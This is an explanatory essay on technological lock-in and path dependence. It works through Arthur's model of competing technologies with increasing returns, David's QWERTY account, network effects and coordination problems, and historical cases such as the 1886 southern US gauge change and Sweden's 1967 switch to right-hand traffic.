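# Increasing Returns, Technological Lock-in and Practical Irreversibility

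## What it means for a technology to be locked in

A technology is locked in when its users keep it because they would lose more than they gained by switching, even if they would choose differently starting afresh. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example. On over half of the world's routes it is four feet eight and a half inches (1.435 metres). The economic historian Douglas Puffert traces this gauge to the English engineer George Stephenson, who copied it from the horse-drawn coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. Engineers have usually preferred a broader gauge, but new lines have nearly always been built to match the lines they connect to.

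The railway gauge case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Adoption means taking up a technology, as a company does when it decides to lay its track at Stephenson's width. The installed base is the technology's existing users and equipment, which here are the railway companies, their track and their rolling stock. Much of what those companies have spent is a sunk cost, because they cannot recover it if they abandon the investment. The switching cost is what a single railway must spend or forgo to change gauge. It must pay for new track and wheels, and it loses through traffic while its neighbours keep the old width. The reversal cost is what a whole group or society must spend or forgo to undo an adoption, including the cost of coordination and of rebuilding the alternative.

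The reversal cost differs from the sum of the individual switching costs. If every railway changed gauge in the same week, none would lose its through traffic, so that part of each company's switching cost would disappear. But the companies would bear the cost of agreeing on a width, a date and how to divide the expense. A change can therefore benefit the group and still leave whichever member has to go first worse off.

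A user stays with a technology as long as G is smaller than C, where G is the gain from the alternative, with future benefits discounted to their present value, and C is the switching cost. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes staying in this case as a Nash equilibrium (nobody does better by moving alone) that is not Pareto-efficient (some other arrangement would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off).

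That inequality does not include past spending on the old technology. Such spending matters indirectly, because the owner only has to run equipment that is already paid for, but has to both buy and run its replacement. Suppose an old locomotive costs 60 a year to run, and a new one costs 40 a year to run plus 30 a year to buy. The owner sensibly keeps the old one. Puffert regards this as the most trivial reason for an inferior technology to survive, since it ends when the old equipment wears out. No gauge-specific equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in use, but the gauge is, so durable equipment cannot be the whole explanation.

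### Where the idea came from

Economists long worked mainly with diminishing returns, the assumption that a product that gets ahead eventually runs into limits. In *Increasing Returns*, Arthur illustrates this with Norwegian hydroelectric power. Engineers use the good sites first and each later dam yields more expensive electricity, so hydro and oil end up sharing the market. Anyone who knows the costs can predict roughly how they will share it, and early luck for either side has no lasting effect.

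The economist W. Brian Arthur studied the opposite case, increasing returns to adoption, in which a technology becomes more attractive to the next adopter as more people adopt it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) asks the reader to imagine an island where cars arrive at about the same time and no driver has any bias towards left or right. At first people drive on both sides. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the other drivers have good reason to join it, and soon they all do. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences alone, because a dog running into the road at the right moment might have decided it. The paper's formal model, explained below, produces the same pattern for competing machines.

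Paul David, an economic historian, made the idea of lock-in famous with the example of the typewriter keyboard. Guinnane and Wright, in *Paul Allen David*, remember him as a strong advocate of the view that "history matters" in economics. David and Arthur met at Stanford in the early 1980s. Arthur (1994), in *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, recalls that he was already using the keyboard example in his talks, and that David, for the sake of argument, raised the standard objection that if a better keyboard existed, people would be using it. David began to research the history himself in late 1984.

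*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent six years improving a writing machine whose type bars jammed when struck in quick succession. He arrived at the layout while trying to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took on the manufacture in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 of the machines in the United States, so a rival could still have overtaken them. Machines without type bars, which avoided the jamming, then appeared. Some used a layout called "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was rapidly settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

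David's explanation centers on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Its pioneers adapted it to the Remington keyboard from the start. He used the story to introduce path dependence, which means that the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events as well as on preferences and costs. Some of those events may be accidents. He also warned that one story could not show how much of the world works this way.

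Arthur's paper was harder to publish. He sent it to the *American Economic Review* twice and to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* once before the *Economic Journal* accepted it after a second appeal. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that had issued the working paper, publication took six years and 14 rewrites. The published version, Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, keeps the central result that chance events can commit an economy to a technological path that is not necessarily efficient. Nobody could have predicted such a path from supply and demand, and ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily alter it.

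Economists resisted the idea of increasing returns for both technical and political reasons. Kenneth Arrow (1994), in his *Foreword* to Arthur's book, likens the study of increasing returns to an underground river that has surfaced only every few decades since Adam Smith. By the early 1970s, on Arthur's account, economists broadly accepted that a properly specified problem has a single equilibrium, or resting point for the market. Increasing returns produce several, and with the theory of the day economists could not predict which one a market would reach. Alfred Marshall had run into this problem in 1890, when he concluded that the market would go to whichever firm first got a good start. Increasing returns also conflicted with the model of perfect competition, in which no firm is large enough to influence the price, because a firm whose costs keep falling as it grows does not stay small.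 Arthur heard the political objection over lunch at Berkeley in 1987, when an eminent economist told him that if increasing returns did exist, the profession could not allow them, or every minor industry would come asking for a hand-out.

Krugman disputes this history in *The Legend of Arthur*, calling the story of a lone dissenter "pure fiction" and noting that mainstream journals had published about 140 papers on increasing returns by 1987. His *An Increasing Returns Chronology* dates influential models of competition under increasing returns to 1975–78, well before Arthur wrote on the subject. Krugman argues that economists had played the idea down because of real conceptual difficulties, which others then partly resolved. He and Arthur disagree about who deserves credit and how hostile the profession was. They differ less on substance than their tone suggests, since Arthur's preface also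 describes an idea that economists had always known but found hard to model mathematically. Arrow sees Arthur's own contribution as treating the growth of a market as a history, with learning through use and random early events built into the model. Page's modest account of the effect on economics, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, is that the belief that markets choose the best technology became conditional.

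### David's conditions

David named three features of the typing business of the 1890s that together fixed the keyboard in place.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to fit one another. A typewriter was of little use to an office without a typist who knew its layout, and David compares the machine to hardware and the typist's trained memory to software. Similarly, a railway that replaces a worn-out wagon needs one that fits the existing track, and when the track wears out, the new track has to fit the existing wagons. The gauge therefore stays the same even after all the original equipment has been replaced.

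David called his next condition economies of scale. Puffert's term, increasing returns in the use of a common technique, is clearer because the number of people using the layout matters, not the size of any factory. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training slightly more valuable to the next student, who by taking it made QWERTY machines slightly more attractive to the next office.

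The remaining condition is quasi-irreversibility of investment, which means that people have put money or effort into something they cannot easily convert to another use. The typists' skill was such an investment. David stresses that typewriter makers could fit a different keyboard more and more cheaply, while the cost of relearning was rising for typists, so the makers adapted to the typists. Employers had little incentive to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm.

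In Puffert's account of how the conditions work together, investments that people cannot readily undo create switching costs. Interrelated parts and the benefits of a common standard make gradual change impractical, since a railway cannot widen its gauge one wagon at a time, and rapid change expensive, since many separate owners have to act together. Each condition is a mechanism with its own models and evidence, explained in the sections below, and can operate without the others. For example, a mine with an isolated tramway has large sunk costs but no need to match its gauge to other lines.

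### Claims that often run together

David's essay claims that different early events could have produced a different keyboard, that QWERTY is hard to replace, and that it is worse than an available alternative (in David's phrase, the industry standardised on "the wrong system"). None of these three claims implies the others, though they are easy to conflate.

Driving on the left or the right is a clear example of a convention that was set by history and persists without doing harm. Precedent determines the side, and Arthur notes that offering individual drivers small incentives would not change it. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, classes the rule of the road as a pure coordination problem, in which any solution is as good as any other as long as everyone adopts the same one.

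History can also shape an outcome that remains easy to change. Some firms sold "Ideal" keyboards in the 1880s because of how their machines had developed, and when the market moved to QWERTY, they added it as an option at little expense. A keyboard was easy for a manufacturer to give up but hard for a typist, so a claim that something is hard to change is incomplete without identifying who would have to change.

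An outcome can be hard to change even when chance had no part in it. Arthur's 1983 paper describes a market in which all adopters have identical tastes and both technologies improve with use. The first buyer picks the technology that is better at the outset, which improves it further, so every later buyer picks it too. The winner is predictable because the order in which buyers arrive makes no difference. Yet once the gap has opened, a small subsidy to the loser will not change what buyers choose. If the loser would have improved faster with use, the market has also settled on the worse technology.

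These claims need different evidence. Path dependence requires a plausible account of how events could have gone differently. Persistence requires figures for the cost of leaving. Inferiority requires a measurement of the alternative and a decision about whether to count switching costs, because a technology can be worse than its alternative when both are compared from scratch but better once those costs are included. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the theory, mainly disputed the claim of inferiority. According to Puffert, they never addressed David's account of how typing instruction had given QWERTY its lead. Even if they are right about the keyboard's merits, typists could still be locked in to it. Lock-in means that leaving a technology is costly, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody could ever go back, as discussed below.

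### Changing supplier, changing technology, doing without

How hard it is to abandon a technology also depends on what its users want to switch to. Suppose an office in 1900 owns several Remington typewriters.

A typewriter buyer might change supplier by buying the same kind of machine from another manufacturer. By then this was easy. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without type bars began to offer the QWERTY layout, so a typist trained on a Remington could carry on working on a competitor's machine.

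Or the office might switch to the "Ideal" layout. This would be a change of technology, meaning a different kind of tool for the same job. The machines would not be a major obstacle, but the typists would have to relearn how to type, and every new recruit would arrive trained on a different layout.

Finally, the office might get rid of its typewriters and have its letters written by hand. This is a return to doing without, in which people do the work with no such tool. The office would need enough clerks who could write quickly and legibly, and customers willing to accept slower service. It might still have employed those clerks soon after buying its first typewriter, but a generation later it would have had to find and train them.

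The difficulty of one of these reversals is a poor guide to the difficulty of another, and sometimes one becomes easier as the other becomes harder. The spread of a single keyboard across the industry made it easy to switch manufacturers but hard to switch keyboards. The competing suppliers an office manager could choose from in 1900 all sold QWERTY machines.

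## How increasing returns lead a market to one technology

In Arthur's model, a market can settle on a single technology even though half its customers initially preferred another. The buyers choose rationally, they know what each technology offers when they choose, and no supplier manipulates them. The result depends on each technology becoming more attractive as more people adopt it, and on buyers arriving in an unpredictable order.

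### Why adoption makes a technology more attractive

One source of increasing returns is learning by using. As a technology is used, its makers learn what to fix, so later versions work better. Arthur gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once actual designs had spent time in the air. Another source is scale. A railway's cost per ton of freight falls as traffic grows, because the track costs much the same to own however many trains run on it. Some technologies also have network effects, meaning that users benefit directly when more people use them (the next section covers these).

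Widely owned machines also appeal to cautious buyers, who can find out more about them. Popular technologies attract complementary ones as well. Petrol cars became more useful as filling stations and mechanics spread, and these spread because people were buying petrol cars.

Some of these sources of increasing returns last longer than others. A buyer can learn most of what there is to know about a machine from its first few dozen owners, but a telephone subscriber may keep gaining from new subscribers for decades. Arthur's basic model leaves out this difference. One of its more important assumptions is that returns rise forever.

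### Two technologies and two types of buyer

Suppose technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated machine. Each buyer keeps the old machine until it breaks down, then has to choose A or B and stays with that choice. Half the buyers are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. A buyer's payoff from a technology is a fixed amount, which reflects the buyer's tastes and circumstances, plus an amount that grows with the number of people who have already adopted that technology.

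| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of past adopters of A and B, and r and s are what each past adoption is worth to an R-type and an S-type. R-types naturally prefer A, so a_R is larger than b_R, while S-types prefer B, so b_S is larger than a_S.

An S-type abandons B when a_S + s·n_A is greater than b_S + s·n_B. Rearranging this gives

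n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s.

The left side is A's lead, and the right side is the strength of the S-type's preference divided by the value of one past adoption. The S-type's decision therefore depends on A's lead, not on the size of the market. Likewise, an R-type abandons A when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R) / r.

Suppose each type values its preferred technology at 5 more than the other, and each past adoption of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. An S-type is indifferent when A is 10 adopters ahead, since that lead is worth 5. Assume that an indifferent buyer chooses the leader.

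While the lead is smaller than 10 in either direction, every R-type takes A and every S-type takes B. The next buyer is equally likely to be either type, so the lead follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability. When A's lead reaches 10, S-types start taking A as well, and from then on the lead only grows. The same happens in B's favour when B is 10 ahead. These two points are called absorbing barriers, because a walk that reaches one never returns to the range between them. With an endless supply of buyers, the walk will reach one of them with probability one. It could avoid both only if the two types stayed closely balanced forever, as in R, S, R, S, and the probability of that is zero.

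The average time to lock-in can be calculated from the square of the lead. If the lead is now d, it will next be d + 1 or d − 1, and the average of their squares is d² + 1. The expected square of the lead therefore rises by one with each adoption. It starts at 0 and is 100 when the walk reaches a barrier, so the average wait is 100 adoptions. If indifferent buyers followed their own preference, the barriers would be at 11 and the average wait would be 121. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online mathematical treatment, settles ties at random, which here gives an average of about 108. The wait also varies widely between markets. With barriers at 10, half of all markets lock in within 76 adoptions, while about one in ten is still open after 200.

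Barriers twice as far apart take four times as long to reach. Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses payoffs adapted from Arthur's 1989 article, in which the preference gap is 2 and each adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's payoff. Lock-in then requires a lead of 20 adoptions, which takes an average of 400 adoptions to reach.

Early luck has a large effect on which technology wins. In the example with barriers at 10, A's chance of winning from a lead of d is (10 + d) / 20. The chance is 50 percent when the two technologies are level, and a run of five R-types at the start raises it to 75 percent. Once A is locked in, a run of five S-types changes nothing, because all five choose A.

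### The cost of winning buyers back

After lock-in, anyone who wants to revive B must pay buyers to choose it. If A is 100 adopters ahead, that lead is worth 50 to an S-type. The S-type's own preference for B offsets 5 of that, so the subsidy must be just over 45. An R-type's preference for A adds 5 instead, so the subsidy must be just over 55.

| A's lead | Subsidy to win back an S-type | Subsidy to win over an R-type |
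|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | 45 | 55 |
| 200 | 95 | 105 |

Paying only the S-types would not bring the lead down. Half of the new buyers are R-types who would still take A, so the lead would stay at around 100 and the payments would never end. To shrink the lead, the sponsor of B has to pay R-types to switch too. Each buyer who takes B reduces the lead by one and lowers the subsidy the next buyer needs by 0.5. Bringing the lead down from 100 to 9, where S-types would choose B unaided, takes 91 buyers and about 2,500 in subsidies. From a lead of 20, it takes 11 buyers and about 80. Even after the sponsor has spent the 2,500, A still wins 95 percent of the time from a lead of 9.

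Arthur points out that this makes it hard for a government to keep two such technologies in balance, for example road and rail freight. A small subsidy does not revive the one that has fallen behind, and a large subsidy can tip the whole market and drive out the other. He concludes that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the market towards it at the outset. But the government knows least then about how each technology will turn out. Arthur admits that the eventual returns may be hard to determine, and cites the controversy over subsidies for solar energy.

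### Constant and diminishing returns

If past adoptions add nothing to the payoff (r and s are zero), the same buyers split the market, and each technology's share approaches half as the market grows. R-types always take A and S-types always take B. The lead is still a random walk, but now without barriers. It can become large, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of buyers. After 10,000 adoptions it is around 100, which moves A's share just half a percentage point from 50 percent.

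With diminishing returns, as in Norwegian hydroelectric power, each adoption of a technology lowers its payoff to the next buyer. If each adoption subtracts 0.5, R-types switch to B when A is more than 10 ahead, and S-types switch to A when B is more than 10 ahead. Past either barrier, both types choose the technology that is behind, so the walk turns back and the lead stays small. After 10,000 adoptions, a lead of 10 gives the leader 50.05 percent of the market.

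Competing technologies can therefore coexist for a long time. In Arthur's example, two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades. The mule could handle a wider range, and since manufacturers had access to different raw cotton, both machines continued to sell.

### Inefficiency, inflexibility, unpredictability and non-ergodicity

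Arthur identifies four properties that markets with increasing returns can have and markets with diminishing returns do not. He defines each precisely, and they do not all have the same cause.

A market is inefficient, in his sense, if buyers end up with options that have lower payoffs than others they left unexplored. In the example above, neither technology is better for everybody, so half the buyers are disappointed whichever wins. A clearer case is Arthur's market of buyers with identical tastes, for which Puffert reproduces a set of payoffs. Technology A gives the first buyer a payoff of 10, which rises by 0.1 with each adoption. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. Every buyer chooses A, although B would have caught up after 30 adoptions. The hundredth buyer gets about 20 from A and could have had nearly 34 from B. The total payoff for the first hundred buyers is 1,495 with A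 and would have been 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

Inflexibility means that a small change in payoffs no longer alters anybody's choice. The table of subsidies shows this, since a subsidy that would have tipped an undecided market has no effect on one far past the barrier. With diminishing returns, small changes can still alter choices. A subsidy of 1 on B, however late it came, would make R-types choose B once A's lead reached 8 instead of 10.

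To define unpredictability, Arthur imagines an observer who knows every preference and every payoff but not the order in which buyers will arrive. He uses "historical small events" to mean whatever is too detailed for the observer's model to include, which here is the order of arrival. The outcome can be unpredictable to the observer even if nothing in the market is truly random. The observer can be sure that one technology will take over, and can calculate the odds for each, but cannot forecast market shares. The odds need not be even. If R-types' preference for A were three times as strong, so that B needed a lead of 30 to win them over, A would win three times out of four.

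The remaining property, non-ergodicity, means that small events do not average out. In an ergodic process, different histories almost always lead to the same result. Under constant returns, for example, almost any sequence of buyers gives each technology about half the market. Under increasing returns, different sequences of R-types and S-types can lead to a market that uses only A or only B.

Inefficiency and inflexibility do not depend on chance, since the market with identical buyers has both.

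Non-ergodicity also affects how historians should explain success. Under constant or diminishing returns, they can reasonably look for the winner's merits, but under increasing returns the winner may be better now because it won. Arthur applies this to the car. Petrol engines seem to have gained their decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day, and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. The study makes a different outcome conceivable, but it is weak evidence that steam would have been better, because it compares a design on paper with an engine that people had been using for seventy years. Arthur himself advises caution about such engineering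 claims.

### The Polya urn

The general model of these processes is an urn of coloured balls. The Polya urn, named after the mathematician George Polya, starts with one red ball and one white one. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles down, without either colour taking over. Early draws have a lasting influence on where it settles, and at the outset every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely.

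In *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987) studied a wider class of processes, in which the chance of adding a red ball can be a non-linear function of red's current share. If red makes up 60 percent of the balls, its share tends to rise when the chance that the next ball is red is 70 percent, and to fall when that chance is 55 percent. Similarly, a market goes to one technology if the leader's chance of the next sale stays above its current share as that share grows, but stays divided if the chance falls below the share at some point.

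Arthur's two types of buyer fit this scheme if the rule can also depend on the total number of balls. The chance that the next buyer takes A is one half while the technologies are close, and jumps to one or zero at the barriers. In the later models of *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1994), the starting point affects both which final shares are possible and how likely each one is.

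### Which results survive more realistic assumptions

Returns that level off weaken the prediction of a single winner the most. Arthur notes that once learning by using is exhausted, the market starts to behave as it would under constant returns, and both technologies can survive. Suppose that in the example each technology stops improving after 40 adoptions, when past adoptions have added 20 to its payoff. If B has passed 30 adoptions by the time A reaches 40, A can never be more than 5 ahead in payoff, so S-types will keep buying B. A technology can therefore lock in the market only if it builds up its lead of 10 within the first 70 adoptions. That happens about 47 percent of the time, and otherwise the technologies share the market indefinitely. If each stopped improving after fewer than 10 adoptions, everyone would keep buying the technology they prefer and lock-in would be impossible.

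The result is similar when each doubling of users adds the same amount to the payoff. S-types then give up B only when A's users outnumber B's by a certain ratio. As the market grows, the actual ratio of A's users to B's drifts towards one if each type follows its own taste, so lock-in may never happen if it doesn't happen early. The process is still non-ergodic in both cases, because the order of the early arrivals decides whether the market becomes a monopoly or stays divided.

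The types also need not be equally common. If 60 percent of buyers are R-types, the formula for unequal arrivals in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A a 98 percent chance of winning. The market still locks in, but the winner is much easier to predict. Small events decide the outcome only when the technologies start out with similar appeal to the market as a whole. The number of buyers matters too, because with only 50, about two thirds of markets would run out of buyers before either technology got 10 ahead.

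Having more than two technologies changes little. When every buyer has slightly different tastes, buyers shift gradually to the leader as it pulls ahead, with no sharp barriers. Arthur suspected that whether a single technology then wins depends on how correlated buyers' preferences are.

Buyers in the basic model do not look ahead. For some technologies they have no reason to, because the design is fixed at purchase and later improvements do not benefit them. When buyers are identical, foresight alone would not lead them to the better technology. The first buyer may know that B has better long-term prospects, but still gets 10 from A and only 4 from B.

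Standards are different because their users benefit from people who adopt later. A buyer who expects A to win has reason to choose it before its lead reaches 10, and if enough buyers expect the same, A wins. Foresight can therefore cause lock-in sooner and from a smaller lead. Arthur concluded in the 1989 version that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in more likely.

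Strategic pricing is a more serious challenge to the claim of inefficiency. In the basic model nobody owns either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis argued, in Puffert's summary, that an owner of B could sell below cost at first and charge more later. Arthur's own numbers support this argument. If nobody owns A, it remains worth 10 to its first buyer, so B's owner has to give the first customer a discount of 6, the next 5.7, down to nothing at the twenty-first. The discounts total 63, a small outlay for control of the market. After that B is worth more than A, and an owner who charges for the difference recovers the whole sum by the forty-first customer.

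The owner has to know those numbers in advance, and Puffert replies that people usually do not in the cases that interest economists. Suppliers and buyers may both believe that A will stay ahead. He notes that Arrow said Arthur's approach applies where people form expectations on limited information, and that David said lock-in may come before anyone has learned what the different paths are worth. If both technologies have owners, both can cut prices, and with imperfect information the result can still depend on early events. The inefficiency is therefore much less likely where one firm owns the better technology, understands its prospects and can afford the early losses. Lock-in still occurs in that case, because this pricing works by locking the market in to B.

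The basic model also leaves out changing conditions and new competitors. Arthur thought that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology for good reasons and circumstances then change. He gave the programming language FORTRAN as an example. In the model, this is like ten R-types followed only by S-types. The S-types all take A, although they would have preferred B in a new market.

A new competitor with no users faces a larger version of the same obstacle. If A has 100 adopters, they add 50 to its value for the next buyer, so the newcomer has to be at least 50 better in itself. With 1,000 adopters, it has to be at least 500 better, and the obstacle keeps growing as long as returns keep rising. If A's returns stop rising at 20, a newcomer that is at least 20 better can overcome the obstacle no matter how many people use A. A newcomer that works with A's existing equipment may get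 much of the benefit of A's users and need only a small advantage of its own.

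## Network effects and the problem of switching together

Buyers in Arthur's model choose once and never switch. Users of a real standard can usually switch, but they may all stay with an old standard even when they would all prefer a new one. This can happen because part of a standard's value to each user comes from its other users, and anyone who switches alone leaves them behind.

### Direct and indirect network effects

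Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish several sources of network effects. The effect is direct when users benefit from being connected to one another, as telephone subscribers do. It is indirect when having more users brings more of something else they want. Personal computer buyers care how many other people own a similar machine, because popular machines attract more software. After-sales service also improves with the number of users. Foreign car makers at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew their service networks were thin and inexperienced.

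The size of a network depends on which products work together. The owner of a stereo record player benefits from everyone else who owns one of any brand, because the same records play on all of them. Makers of quadraphonic (four-channel) players used incompatible discs, so each version had its own, smaller network.

Buyers therefore have to guess how many others will join. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is its value to that customer with no other users and v(y) is the value of belonging to a network of expected size y. Even though the model allows only expectations that turn out to be correct, the same costs and tastes can produce several outcomes. Competing firms may share the market, or one firm may have all of it because everyone expected it to. The single-firm outcome is possible when network effects are strong compared with what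 people would pay for the product on its own.

### A hundred users who would all rather switch

Suppose 100 people use an old standard, which is worth 10 to each of them plus 0.1 for every user it has. A new standard is worth 14 plus 0.1 for every user. Each person now gets 20 and would get 24 if everyone switched, but someone who switched alone would get only 14.1.

| Users who have already moved | Value to the next user of staying | Value to the next user of moving |
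|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 19.0 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 16.1 |
| 29 | 17.1 | 17.0 |
| 30 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 19.1 |
| 99 | 10.1 | 24.0 |

Once a critical mass of 30 users has moved, each remaining user gains by following. Like the barriers in Arthur's model, the critical mass marks the point where people's choices change, but here a group can get past it by moving together. A group of 30 would get only 17 each until others joined, but a group of 61 would be better off even if nobody followed.

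A small subsidy may achieve nothing. A payment of 3 to anyone who moves would cut the critical mass to 15, but the first user would still lose 2.9 by moving alone. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this research, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) point out that better coordination might solve such a problem without payments. An organiser could promise to compensate anyone who moved if too few others followed. If all 100 users believed the promise, they would all move and the organiser would pay nothing.

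Users could also be in this position without an old standard to leave. Farrell and Klemperer use the term splintering for a market with several small, incompatible networks whose users would all be better off on one large one. Their example, which they take from the economist Jeffrey Rohlfs, is the fax machine, which dates from 1843 but was held back by incompatible systems until the industry agreed on a standard in the late 1970s.

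### When delay arises

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that users can avoid this trap if they know one another's preferences and choose in turn. Suppose the 100 users belong to two organisations of 50. If the first organisation moves alone, its members get 19 each instead of 20. Members of the second then get 15 each if they stay and 24 if they move, so the second moves too. The first can foresee this, so it moves. Farrell and Klemperer find the argument fairly convincing for two groups. With 100 separate users, the first user has to trust a much longer chain of reasoning.

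Delay can return when users are unsure of one another's preferences. Suppose a single user believes that either everybody else will follow at once or nobody will. Moving is worth 24 if the others follow and 14.1 if they don't, so the user needs to be about 60 percent confident that they will. An organisation of 50 needs to be only 20 percent confident, because it brings half the network with it. In Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, two firms may each be willing to follow the other to a new standard but not to move first. They then stay with the old standard, although both would gain from the new one.

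Talking can help if the users want the same thing. It helps less when they disagree about which standard to choose, because each side may hold out, hoping the other will give in. Farrell and Klemperer describe this as a war of attrition, in which the delay can use up much of the gain from agreeing. They cite Timothy Simcoe's research on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. He found longer delays where participants had more patents or commercial interests at stake.

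An installed base can delay a switch even when everyone is fully informed. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies changes that have to happen gradually, so that the earliest adopters of a new standard bear more than their share of the losses from being incompatible with everyone else. In one of the paper's models, existing users cannot switch, and only new users can build the new network. *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"* (Lai, 2009) sets out a version in which benefits rise linearly with the number of users, so the problem can be quantified.

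Keep the values from the example, but treat them as monthly benefits. The old standard has 100 users, one new user arrives each month, and users discount future benefits by 1 percent a month. The first newcomer compares these present values:

| The newcomer's choice | Later arrivals choose the old standard | Later arrivals choose the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| Old standard | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| New standard | 1,400 | 2,400 |

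A benefit of 14 a month forever is worth 1,400 today, and a further 0.1 a month for each new arrival adds 1,000. The newcomer should choose whichever standard later arrivals will choose, so either can win. But if the old standard had more than 140 users, the newcomer would choose it even if everyone afterwards took the new one, so the new standard could never get started.

A switch is not always desirable. If newcomers adopt the new standard, existing users lose the benefit of their own network's future growth, which is worth 1,000 to each of them. Under Lai's formula for the total gain, the new standard in this example makes people better off overall only if the old one has fewer than 20 users when the new one appears. Below that number, a worthwhile switch may fail to start, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. Between 20 and 140 users, newcomers may make a switch that does more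 harm than good, which they call excess momentum.

The other 1986 model has no newcomers. Two existing users get chances to switch at random times, and whichever switches first is incompatible with the other for a while. If switching first is worse than being left behind, each may wait for the other even though both want to switch. Farrell and Saloner named this the penguin effect, after penguins that wait at the water's edge for another to jump in first because there may be predators in the water.

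Suppliers can exploit these delays. The owner of an old standard can cut its price until the installed base is too large for a rival to overcome, then raise the price again. A company with a new product can announce it early, so that some buyers wait instead of adding to the old network. Farrell and Saloner show that both tactics can determine which standard wins, and that an early announcement can succeed even when switching to the new product makes people worse off overall.

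### The gauge change of 1886

By the 1880s, North American railways had reduced their many gauges to two main ones. Lines in the southern United States mostly had rails five feet apart, while the rest of the country used Stephenson's gauge of four feet eight and a half inches. A southern railway that changed alone would have gained a connection to the North but lost its connection to its southern neighbours.

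The southern companies changed gauge together, converting 13,000 miles of track over two days, according to *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019). An earlier version of the study, *The Ties that Bind* (Gross, 2016), gives the dates as 31 May and 1 June 1886. *The Days They Changed the Gauge* (1966) puts the distance at 11,500 miles.

The two-day conversion depended on a good deal of earlier work. Chest of Books' *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 2* describes how workers adapted the wagons' brakes by bending the metal hangers into their new position without removing them, which took less than two minutes each. According to Part 3, about a week before the main change, one railway converted some 200 miles between Rome, Georgia, and Selma, Alabama, and sent men from its other divisions to watch and help. It also spent the 48 hours before the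 change clearing its lines, so freight was interrupted for longer than the conversion itself took.

Gross argues that the companies may have been able to organise this change because they already belonged to a cartel, an agreement to limit competition among themselves. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, the Cato Institute's summary of his research, explains that the cartel gave its members a way to coordinate, to take account of how each company's gauge affected the others, and to recover the fixed cost of conversion. Railway share prices at the time suggest that investors expected large profits for the southern companies, especially those located where the two gauges had met.

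Gross's freight records show that, on the routes he studied, a large share of traffic shifted from steamships to railways, but total shipments and prices did not change. He suggests that collusion limited the wider benefits, since companies that agree on prices have little reason to pass on their savings. The arrangement that solved the coordination problem therefore also helped the railways keep the gains.

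### Sweden changes sides

A country's drivers must all switch sides of the road at the same time. Sweden moved from driving on the left to the right at five in the morning on 3 September 1967. Voters had rejected the change by a large majority in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved it in 1963, which gave the authorities four years to prepare the roads and instruct drivers.

The southern railways needed an agreement among companies, whereas the Swedish state could bind every driver by law. The law only had to set a date that everyone believed in, without making driving on the right more attractive in itself. But as the referendum shows, an authority that can organise a change may impose it on many people who do not want it.

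### Converters between standards

A converter lets users of different standards work together, so they do not all have to move at once. In the 100-user example, suppose a converter gives anyone on the new standard the full benefit of the people still on the old one. The first user to move then gets 24 instead of 14.1, and would gain even after paying up to 4 for the converter. The first user would also gain from an imperfect converter, as long as it preserved about 60 percent of the benefit from the other 99 users.

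In a 1988 article, Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn described how "gateway technologies" let incompatible electricity systems work together. In the late nineteenth century, some electricity companies supplied direct current and others alternating current, which was cheaper to send over long distances. The rotary converter turned alternating current into direct current, so a company could supply an existing direct-current district from a distant alternating-current power station without first replacing its customers' equipment.

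Converters also change who has to agree to make products compatible. Katz and Shapiro point out that every participating firm has to accept a common standard, whereas one firm can build an adapter by itself. In the 1960s, the computer maker Honeywell developed a program that let its machines run software written for IBM's. A firm with a small network has good reason to build an adapter, because its customers gain access to a much larger network. The firm with the large network may object because it could lose customers. By 1985, video game makers were fighting in court and in the market over adapters that let one company's console play another's games.

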